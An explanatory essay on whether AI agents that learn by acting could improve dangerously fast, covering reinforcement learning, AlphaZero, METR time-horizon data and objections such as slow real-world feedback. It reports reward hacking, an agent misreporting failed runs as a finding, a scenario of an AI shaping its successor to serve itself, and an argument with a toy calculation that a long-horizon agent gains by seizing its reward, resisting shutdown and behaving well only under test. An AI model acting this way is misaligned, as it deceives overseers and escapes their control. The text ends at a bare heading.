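# Will AI Agents That Learn by Acting Improve Dangerously Fast? The Case for Concern and the Strongest Objections

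## What does "rapid capability growth from AI agents" mean?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over many steps, acting and then responding to what happens. Some researchers expect agents that learn from the results of their own actions to improve too fast for people to notice and correct mistakes in time, with catastrophic consequences. Others doubt this for largely separate reasons: real-world results arrive slowly, checking work takes time and money, computing power is scarce, companies take years to adopt new tools, and a system can be superb at programming without being much use elsewhere. The question is difficult partly because "rapid growth" covers several claims, and people often offer evidence for one as evidence for another.

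### From language model to agent

Most current agents have a large language model at their core. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set these weights by training the network to predict text that people wrote. On its own, the model takes in text and puts out text. Engineers turn it into an agent by placing it in a loop. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, the system observes its state (files, the output of a tool, an error message), chooses an action such as running some code, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. This definition covers a model with tools and a memory, but not the same model answering a single question once.

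A tool-using agent acts by running code, browsing the web, operating software or controlling equipment. The work can be routine. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the uses it lists for the model include filling in online forms, updating customer records, and installing software and then troubleshooting any problems that appear on the screen.

### One agent, one episode

Suppose a calendar program loses every appointment on 29 February, and a developer wants to train a coding agent to fix bugs like this. The agent's first observation is the bug report and a list of files. Its first action might be to search for the code that handles dates, and its next observation is the search results. The agent opens a file, changes the rule for leap years and runs the program's tests. Two of the forty tests fail because the change has broken appointments that repeat every week. The agent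 reads the error messages, revises the code, runs the tests again and stops when all forty pass.

The training software then runs further tests that the agent has not seen and turns the outcome into a number called the reward, such as 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A complete attempt at a task, from the bug report to the reward, is called an episode.

So far nothing in the model has changed. Reinforcement learning changes the model through trial and error, making actions that lead to higher reward more likely. In one common version, the model attempts the same task many times, and the software compares each attempt's reward with the average for the batch. If 4 attempts out of 16 succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The software then adjusts the model's weights slightly, making the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in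 failed attempts less likely, in proportion to the scores. It repeats this process many thousands of times, moving to another task each time.

If all sixteen attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, so the tasks have to be hard but not so hard that the model never succeeds. Because one score covers the whole episode, rewarding a correct repair also makes any pointless steps taken along the way more likely. The score also depends only on the tests, so an attempt that produces the expected outputs by some trick earns the same 1 as a real fix. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture.

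### Where the learning happens

The calendar exercise takes place in a simulated environment, a sealed copy of the program with no real users. The agent's mistakes don't cause anyone to miss an appointment, and the developer can run thousands of copies at once and reset them at will. But the agent can learn only what the copy contains.

An agent could also train on real-world feedback, which is information about success that comes from the consequences of an action outside a simulator. The reward for the repair would then depend on whether it still held up after a month with actual customers. Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* forecasts that experience of this general sort will come to dwarf human-written data as a source of AI progress. It proposes rewards such as exam results for a tutoring agent, and heart rate and sleep for a health assistant. But it describes the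 language systems of its own day as typically carrying little or nothing over from one episode to the next.

Finally, an agent can adapt within a task without changing its weights. The coding agent did this when it read the error about weekly appointments and changed its approach. The lesson was in the text the model was working from, and it is lost when the episode ends unless the surrounding software saves it as a note or a reusable skill. Chen and colleagues point out that these saved notes and skills can accumulate indefinitely.

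Silver and Sutton also count adaptation within a task as reinforcement learning. Reserving the term for training that changes the weights is more helpful for thinking about speed. A developer can give updated weights to every copy of the model at once, while something an agent works out partway through a task improves only that attempt.

### AlphaZero

The standard example of fast learning by acting is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the London company DeepMind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess but no other chess knowledge, such as human games or the value of a queen. Its neural network took in a position and produced a probability for each move and a value *v*, an estimate of how the game would end. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations,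 using the network's estimates to focus on the promising ones. The search generally produced better move probabilities than the network's initial ones.

AlphaZero played both sides in this way until the game ended, which gave an exact score *z* under the rules: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training then moved *v* towards *z* by reducing the squared error (*z* − *v*)², and moved the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. As the network improved, the search improved too, which produced better games to learn from.

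After four hours of this, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program with a lot of hand-coded knowledge. In shogi, or Japanese chess, it passed the champion program Elmo in under two hours. The fully trained chess version then played a hundred games against Stockfish and lost none.

The four-hour figure is slightly misleading. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games, and *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts the total at about 20 million games, or roughly a thousand an hour on each chip. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. AlphaZero therefore learned quickly but had poor sample efficiency, meaning that it needed a lot of data or practice to reach a given level of skill. It could practise this much because each extra game took very little time and computing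 power.

Three features of chess made this possible: the rules are fully known, a computer can therefore simulate the game perfectly, and the final score is exact. A simulated patient, by contrast, depends on guesses about real patients. Few paid jobs have all three features. Programming comes closer than most, since code already runs on a computer and test results are clear, but passing the tests is only part of what makes a program good. Silver and Sutton, strong advocates of this kind of learning, concede that agents trained in simulators did not progress from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones.

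### Four claims

The case for concern has four parts, and they need separate evidence.

1. Agents improve quickly.
2. The improvement accelerates, so that each gain arrives sooner than the one before.
3. The improvement spreads to nearly all tasks. At the far end of this lies general superiority, meaning a system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones.
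4. The result is catastrophic, because people can no longer correct what goes wrong.

AlphaZero is excellent evidence that a program can improve quickly, but not that its skill will help people build better AI, transfer to other tasks, or become dangerous. Superhuman chess skill endangers no one, and AlphaZero's did not help anyone at DeepMind write a better learning algorithm. The skill did not transfer between games either. Silver and colleagues used the same general algorithm for each game but trained a separate copy, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

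The main objections divide along the same lines. Slow real-world feedback counts against quick improvement, at least outside games and code. The effort of checking work counts against both quick improvement and the spread to tasks that lack an automatic test. Limits on computing power and delays in each round of building a better system count against acceleration. Uneven capabilities count against the spread to nearly everything, since a system can be very good at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder. Slow adoption and regulation count against the step to catastrophe, since a system can do less harm if it isn't connected to anything important.

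The worry can remain even if any one of these links breaks. Growth that never accelerates may still reach a dangerous level, only later. An agent that is very bad at most jobs may still be extremely good at breaking into computers. And even if an objection is right that growth will be slower, whether slower growth is safer depends on what people do with the extra time.

### How fast is "rapid"?

"Rapid" can mean months, a few years or decades, and writers do not always specify which. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, mentions economic models in which automated AI research produces many years of progress in months. A change that took five years would feel slow to a software company but very fast to a legislature. Even if it took three decades, the same change would be fast by the standards of the Industrial Revolution. An objection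 that adds five years to the timetable therefore seriously undermines a forecast in months but barely affects one in decades.

The most familiar measure is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability, often 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs. This length indicates the task's difficulty, and an agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task in much less time. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and all have clear criteria for success. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that the horizon on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*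 (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

Growth can be quick without accelerating in the sense that matters here. If a horizon of 16 hours doubles every four months, it reaches 2,048 hours, about a working year, after seven doublings, or 28 months. The growth is quick, but each doubling takes as long as the last. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took a tenth less time than the one before, the same seven doublings would take about 21 months, and all later doublings, however many, would fit within 40 months of the start. No real process could follow that curve to its end. The two curves differ by less than half a month after two doublings, and the measurements are far too imprecise to tell them apart that early. When the horizon appeared to jump from about 5 hours to about 12 between two Claude models released ten weeks apart, Cotra gave the second figure a 95%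 range of 5.3 to 66 hours, which runs from almost no change to a more than tenfold increase. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, warn that the abilities in question are also getting harder to measure.

As of December 2026, agents can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Agents do less well on messier work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures from November in which agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of models after training. METR (2026) found that Claude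 Mythos 5.2, from the AI company Anthropic, was a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and thought it unlikely, though not certain, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, by Hong at the research group Epoch AI, tested six models on the group's own tasks, and none met the standard it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round of the same project, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those blanks as a key finding about what the models could do.

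## Why do some researchers expect fast growth, and why would it be dangerous?

### Machines that design machines

The oldest version of the argument comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", he wrote. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

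Much of this is true by definition, since a machine that beats everyone at everything also beats them at designing machines. But "unquestionably" is doubtful, because the gains could shrink. If successive machines improved by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, with each gain half the previous one, progress could continue forever without getting more than 22% beyond the starting point. Good needed a further premise about how large the gains are and how quickly they come, and most of the serious objections dispute that premise.

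Modern versions of the argument don't require anyone to build Good's machine first. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which AI helps to build better AI, even if people still do almost all the work and the gains soon taper off. By that definition, it has already begun. AI has helped researchers find better training algorithms and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and it writes code for newer AI systems. It is still an open question whether this help compounds.

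Growth has also been fast without much learning by acting. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three trends of the past decade. Every year, each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute". They acknowledge that nobody knows how this converts into ability. If each new ability needs exponentially more computing power, progress could be slow even at that rate.

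But they also point out that costs would keep falling even if spending stopped growing. If costs fell fourfold each year, AI work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Many people could then afford whatever the best systems can do today at enormous expense, including anything dangerous.

### From human data to experience

Silver and Sutton expect fast growth for a different reason. They think human writing, which language models have mostly learned from, is close to its limit as a source of progress in mathematics, coding and science, because developers have used most of the high-quality material or soon will. Existing text also lacks proofs that nobody has found yet. A fixed program that generates practice problems won't help for long, because a strong agent outgrows it. The agent's own experience is the only source of data that improves as the agent does. For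 example, a better coding agent gets far enough into a hard project to meet problems that a weaker one never reaches.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check step by step. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years. It then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning, and became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI has since gone much further in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, with a machine-checked proof that Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) reports another machine-checked proof, which settled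 a long-open question about quantum computers.

So an agent can generate a thousand times as much experience as humans have recorded, at least where a machine can check the work. But formal mathematics is a closed world, like chess, and Silver and Sutton want agents to learn outside such worlds. They propose two changes to make this possible.

The first is to replace short episodes with streams. A stream is one continuous run of actions and observations that lasts for months or years, so the agent can carry lessons forward and accept worse results today for a benefit much later. An agent looking for a new material, for instance, could run simulations, suggest real experiments and learn from the results.

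The second change is to use grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. Silver and Sutton give the example of a cake recipe. An expert can read the recipe and score it, or somebody can bake the cake, eat it and report whether it was good. An agent that learns only from the expert can't discover a good recipe that the expert wrongly dislikes, so the expert's judgement limits how far the agent can improve. They make the same argument about reasoning. An agent that had learned only from the writings of 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and it would have needed experiments to get beyond them.

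This part is a forecast, and AlphaProof does little to test it. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Silver's start-up, which is based on the general idea, has since raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of $5 billion, to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Investors evidently take the forecast seriously, and Silver now has a large financial interest in its being right.

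### Coding first, then everything else

The best-known scenario for fast growth is *AI 2027*, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in 2025. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* retells the general storyline, in which AI first becomes good enough at coding and AI research to automate improving AI. This is the easiest place to start because computers can check code and AI companies already employ the experts. Within a few months, the automated researchers produce training data and practice environments for the next generation and find a learning algorithm that needs as little data as a person does. The new systems then learn other fields mostly from synthetic material, with a small amount of real-world data to confirm that the learning worked. Less than a year after AI takes over its own improvement, it can transform the world.

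The argument for fast growth depends mostly on the step from coding to everything else. Knowing how to program doesn't teach anyone medicine, but Tom Davidson, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, argues that the ability to learn would carry over. A system that could quickly pick up law, drug discovery and computer games would probably have a learning method that works on most things, even if no particular skill moved from one to another. Davidson also points out that people have such a method, which shows that it is possible. A teenager learns to drive in something like 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than the driverless-car company Waymo needed. This is a good reason to think that a far more efficient algorithm exists, but a much weaker reason to think that researchers, whether human or AI, will find it within months.

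Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "the takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D is happening" and that what comes after it is nearly impossible to forecast. Kokotajlo pushed his own predicted dates back by a few years and later brought them forward by 11 months.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week investigation inside the company, provides some direct evidence about the first stage. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed 80% of it to help from AI. They found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

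The size of the speed-up is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Even if the pace of AI progress has doubled, future progress depends on whether the pace keeps rising. Ten years of progress at the old pace would take five years if the pace doubled once and stayed there, but only two and a half if it doubled again every year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers the compounding case and concludes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts full recursive self-improvement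 possibly less than a year away and notes that a twofold speed-up is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. Both conclusions depend on acceleration causing further acceleration, which a single estimate of the current pace can't establish.

### How long a task can agents finish?

The longest-running measurement of agents' progress is METR's time horizon. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to complete each task as fast as they can. For most tasks, METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. An agent then attempts every task six times. Software and human reviewers check for reward hacking, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length.

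In the standard version of the curve, the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^*b*, where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls off. An imaginary agent with *h* = 8 hours and *b* = 1 has even odds on an eight-hour task, 2-to-1 odds (67%) on a four-hour task and 4-to-1 odds (80%) on a two-hour task. Its 50% horizon is therefore eight hours and its 80% horizon is two, so it matters which of the two someone quotes.

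*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. It gave OpenAI's model o3 a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the leading horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

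These numbers are fairly consistent. Going from 110 minutes to 40 hours takes about four and a half doublings, and the two models came out 17 months apart, which works out to 3.8 months per doubling. At the old pace, the same increase would have taken more than two and a half years. METR changed its set of tasks in between, so this is only a rough check.

METR attaches many warnings to the measure. In the summer of 2026, it considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was then using. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, but the lengths of some are estimates. The human times are for people new to the project, such as a new hire or freelancer, so someone who already knew the code might finish a two-hour task in far less time. A 50% horizon is also an average across tasks, and the success rate on a single task can be very different. GPT-5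 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of around that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The most important warning is that agents' performance depends on the kind of work. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and agents' scores drop substantially when people grade the whole result instead of running automatic tests. The November update also included some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good evaluations is part of AI research, so this weakness affects the first stage of the *AI 2027* story as well as the later ones.

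Two outside reanalyses tested how reliable the trend is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including failed attempts and guessed durations. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one plausible kind of error could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope, so it doesn't affect the doubling time. But an error that grows with task length could make the doubling time wrong too. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test.

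Fithian (2026) questioned the time-horizon scale in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This made progress look faster than it was while models were moving through the 2-to-30-minute range. Current models are far past that range, so this effect can't explain the recent doublings.

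Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tested whether the trend holds on real work by comparing it with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's figure. The exact ratios deserve some caution because METR did not measure the horizons in this comparison directly, and Naam reconstructed them from an index of benchmark scores.

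A gap of that size is a serious problem for using the chart to forecast what agents will do in an office next year, but it weakens the underlying worry less. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each, so if real work followed the same curve, it would lag by less than two years. Naam's finding that the gap is growing is a stronger objection. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short period to judge from, but if that pattern continues, the lag will keep growing.

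The horizon data are also weak evidence that growth is faster than exponential. When METR compared curves for models released from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. Doubling times have been shorter since then, which could be the start of faster-than-exponential growth or a one-time change in the growth rate.

### Why speed would make things worse

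The case so far rests partly on measurement. Agents are improving quickly at checkable tasks, and AI probably speeds up the research that produces them. The claim that this improvement will spread to nearly everything rests on argument, as does most of what follows about danger. Ord briefly gives four reasons to think that recursive self-improvement could be extremely dangerous, but he doesn't estimate how large any of the effects would be.

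Ord's first reason is that capabilities would probably speed up more than the work of keeping them safe, which includes technical safety research, deliberation inside the companies, and society's efforts to understand what is happening and respond. For example, METR's investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks, and at a doubled pace the models improved about as much in that time as they would previously have improved in 22. AI can also help with safety research, and might speed up the coding and experiments just as much. But company boards and parliaments still have to meet and debate, and better models won't make them do that twice as fast.

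Ord's second reason is that a single AI with bad aims could deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it. This becomes possible once AI writes the training data, reward software and tests for its successor. *AI 2027* describes a version of this in which a system called Agent-4, whose goals have drifted from those of its developers, is assigned to design Agent-5 and builds it to serve Agent-4. A flaw in one model has no particular tendency to reappear in the next when human researchers do the work, but it can become permanent if the flawed model designs its own successor. A slower loop gives people more chances to catch the flaw before they hand that work over.

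The third reason is that each release would bring a larger jump in capability. Suppose a company releases a model every four months, and each has twice the time horizon of the last. If growth became four times as fast and the schedule stayed the same, each model would have sixteen times the time horizon of the last. People would never use the versions in between, which might have caused small accidents that people could have learned from. The company could return to smaller steps by releasing a model every month, but society would then have only a month to learn from each one.

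The fourth reason, which follows from the same arithmetic, is that faster growth would widen the leader's lead. A rival four months behind has half the leader's horizon at today's pace and would have a sixteenth of it at the faster pace. Ord expects this to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. It would also put pressure on everyone in the race, since a company that delayed a few weeks for extra testing would lose much more ground to its rivals than it would now.

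If Ord is right, people would have less time and fewer warnings, and whoever was ahead would have more power. But three of his reasons explain only how fast growth would worsen almost any problem with AI, and his second reason assumes an AI that already has bad aims. The case for catastrophe also needs an explanation of why a system that people built and trained would work against them.

### Protecting the reward

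*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, published in Science in 2024 by Michael Cohen and colleagues, gives one reason such agents could be dangerous. It considers an agent that plans over a long period to collect as much reward as possible. People control the reward, because they can change how the software calculates it, retrain the agent or switch it off. That control puts the agent's future reward at risk, so a capable enough agent would collect more reward by removing it.

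A toy calculation shows what the argument depends on. An agent earns one point for each day of satisfactory work. Every day there is a 1% chance that people retrain it or shut it down, after which it earns nothing. It can instead try to seize control of the computer that awards the points. If it succeeds, it collects a point a day without interruption, and if it fails, it gets nothing.

Over ten days, honest work brings in about 9.5 points on average, so the attempt is worthwhile only if it has a better than 95% chance of success. Over a thousand days, honest work brings in only about 99 points, because someone will almost certainly have stepped in long before the end. The attempt could bring in 1,000, so a 10% chance of success is enough. The agent has no ill will in either case, and the two cases differ only in how far ahead it plans.

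Silver and Sutton want agents that learn from streams of experience lasting years and pursue long-term rewards, which are the conditions under which an agent gains most from interfering with people. To guard against a crude reward going wrong, they suggest that a second neural network combine the measured signals into a reward that suits the user's goal, and keep adjusting it in response to the user's feedback. That would help correct a mistake, such as a fitness agent pushing someone too hard. But it doesn't obviously help with the problem Cohen and colleagues describe, because the user's feedback would then help determine the reward, and a capable agent could gain by manipulating the user.

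The weakest point in the argument is the assumption that a trained agent wants reward. Making rewarded actions more likely doesn't ensure that the network adopts reward as its goal. It might instead acquire habits that happened to score well, or a real interest in finishing the task. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Science article co-author Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, argues more broadly that an agent with almost any long-range goal has a reason to keep itself running, because it can't achieve much after a shutdown, and to keep people from changing the goal. This argument doesn't assume that the agent wants reward, but it still requires a stable long-range goal, which a collection of habits might not amount to.

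Tests provide only limited evidence about this danger. Reward hacking is common enough that METR screens for it in every evaluation, but exploiting a badly written test is still far from resisting the people who wrote it. Cohen and colleagues also doubt that testing could show whether very capable agents are safe. A safe test must deny the agent any real opportunity to take control, and an agent that recognized this would have good reason to behave well until it got one. They concluded that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

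Speed matters because of the threshold in the toy calculation. While an agent's chance of success is far below 10%, a sensible agent keeps working rather than trying to seize control. With slow growth, that chance might rise gradually over many models, some of which would misjudge it, try too early and fail visibly. If each release is sixteen times as capable as the last, the chance could go from negligible to sufficient in a single release, and the first attempt anyone noticed might succeed.

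## How much does waiting for real-world results slow learning?

So far, agents have improved fastest where a computer can grade their work within minutes. A lot of useful knowledge takes longer to get. Suppose an agent is breeding wheat for a dry region. It chooses which plants to cross, a farm sows the seed, and the harvest comes in months later. If the farm sows ten thousand plots, the agent can compare ten thousand crosses in one season. But the agent can't cross this year's best plants until it knows which ones they are, so ten rounds of breeding take ten harvests, however many plots there are.

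This is serial time, meaning it has to pass in sequence and running more copies can't shorten it. The harm a failure could do adds to the delay. The agent can try strange ideas if a bad cross wastes only a handful of seed, but if it could ruin a farmer's year, farmers will agree only to small changes, and the agent will learn less from each harvest.

Silver and Sutton suggest that waiting for real-world results may act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement, and they count this as a safety benefit. AI may help design a new drug, for example, but the drug still needs real-world trials, which take time. However, this would slow only improvement that needs physical experience, and their best examples of fast learning, AlphaZero and AlphaProof, needed none.

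### The speed limit argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make a broader version of the argument. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and one of their main reasons is that "adoption puts a speed limit on innovation", as Narayanan puts it in *AI as Normal Technology*. They think models have already learned what they can from the internet and must now learn by doing, in rounds that each have to wait for the previous one. A company releases a product, some customers try it, the developers learn from its failures what to fix, and the improved product reaches more customers and fails in new ways.

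In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how waiting for real-world results would affect an agent that books travel. Its developers have to wait while it deals with real airlines and cancelled flights, and few travellers want it to practise on them. Narayanan thinks programmers won't always have to write a rule for every odd case, because the agent can learn those cases, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organisations.

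Narayanan also distinguished how hard it is to collect data from how much harm errors do. An agent that writes a poor research report wastes some of the reader's time, while a shopping agent can spend the user's money on the wrong thing. Narayanan thought this difference explained why research agents had become useful sooner than shopping agents.

The argument is strongest for knowledge about people and institutions. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's paper, quotes their claim that the social cost of experiments sets "hard limits" on how fast AI can acquire such knowledge. An agent can't cut taxes in a thousand countries to find out whether that raises employment. Narayanan and Kapoor add that societies probably won't let AI developers scale up experiments on people quickly, and shouldn't. That part of the limit depends on what people allow, so it could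 weaken if a government relaxed its rules or a reckless company ignored them. Natural delays, such as the time wheat takes to ripen, would remain.

### Twenty years of self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the self-driving car. In theory, it improves in much the same way as AlphaZero. Better driving lets the cars operate in more realistic conditions, which produces better data and so improves the driving further. AlphaZero went through this loop in hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades.

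Waymo's record in 2026 shows that learning from real-world results has come far but is still slow. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. A person driving 10,000 miles a year would need 27,000 years to cover that distance. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse.

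Yet on 5 November, three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into an active construction closure on a Californian freeway. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It still gives more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

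Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents. It made changes and began resuming the rides in late July, but California's regulators found that the cars were still entering construction zones. The ban came about six months after the first pause, and both were responses to the same type of mistake.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo changes its software and vehicles constantly, so many of the 270 million miles behind its safety figures come from cars that differ from today's. By the time a fleet has driven far enough to show how safe one version is, the company may have moved on to another.

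It isn't clear how much of self-driving's two decades of slow progress was due to waiting for real-world results. *Autonomy 2.0* (Jain, Del Pero and colleagues, 2021), a paper by engineers at the ride-hailing company Lyft, blames too much hand-engineering, too much reliance on road tests and the high cost of running fleets. If that's right, some of those years were spent on poor methods, and a field that starts with better ones could move faster. Mistakes are also unusually hard to correct in driving. A car has to make a long series of quick decisions that it can't take back, whereas an agent writing a contract can show someone the draft. Self-driving is good evidence that the need for real-world feedback can delay a technology for many years, but agents will probably learn most office work faster.

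### How much can an agent learn from one result?

A slow result may also contain very little information. If the reward is simply pass or fail, information theory sets an upper limit on what an agent can learn from it. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent succeeds with probability *p*, the result of one episode provides on average at most

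*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

At *p* = 0.5, this is 1 bit. At *p* = 0.01, it is about 0.08 bits, because the agent nearly always fails and learns little from another failure. The agent would need about twelve such episodes to get as much information as it could from one episode at *p* = 0.5.

An agent that runs one episode at a time can finish 43,200 one-minute coding tests in the 30 days it takes to finish one business project. If it has even odds of success on both, it can learn up to 43,200 times as much from the tests in that time. If it succeeds at only 1% of the projects but still has even odds on the tests, the ratio rises to more than 500,000.

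A developer with enough money could run 43,200 projects at once and collect as many results each month as the coding agent's tests produce. But all of the projects' results would come from the same version of the project agent and arrive together at the end, so the developer could update that agent only once. The developer could update the coding agent after every thousand tests, or 43 times in the month, with each version practising on problems that the last one couldn't solve.

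Ord makes a similar comparison for computing power in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, October 2025). A model learning to predict text can gain up to 16 bits of information from each token (a word or part of a word) early in training, and about 3 bits later on. An agent working on a long task may produce more than a million tokens before it finds out whether it passed. That result gives it at most one bit, or less than a millionth of a bit per token. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman, who calls one bit a month "a slow way to make progress" for an agent learning to run month-long projects.

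These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. Some bits are also more useful than others. It nearly always helps to know whether a repair worked, but it rarely helps to know the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Time horizons have kept growing quickly since Ord wrote the essay, even though longer tasks give fewer results for the same computing power. Models can evidently improve a lot from a few bits, at least on the kinds of task that developers choose for training.

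More detailed feedback can also raise the limit on how much information each reward provides. If the calendar agent's reward were the number of tests it passed out of forty, the 41 possible scores could provide up to 5.4 bits instead of 1. Ord notes that a finely graded reward could in theory provide 32 bits, but doubts that a model could use more than a few.

The agent could learn much more from what it sees along the way. During a month-long project, it might read thousands of error messages, complaints and sales figures. Silver and Sutton suggest giving an agent a world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions and which the agent keeps correcting as it sees the real consequences. It can then learn from every observation. A builder whose first house takes twice as long as planned likewise learns much more than that the project failed.

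With feedback like this, the one-bit limit is no longer a serious obstacle for many projects. The wait itself is harder to remove. If early observations predict the final outcome well, the agent can act on them without waiting for it. But if a drug damages the liver in the tenth month of treatment, nine months of good results won't reveal that.

### A 21-hour search and a 52-week trial

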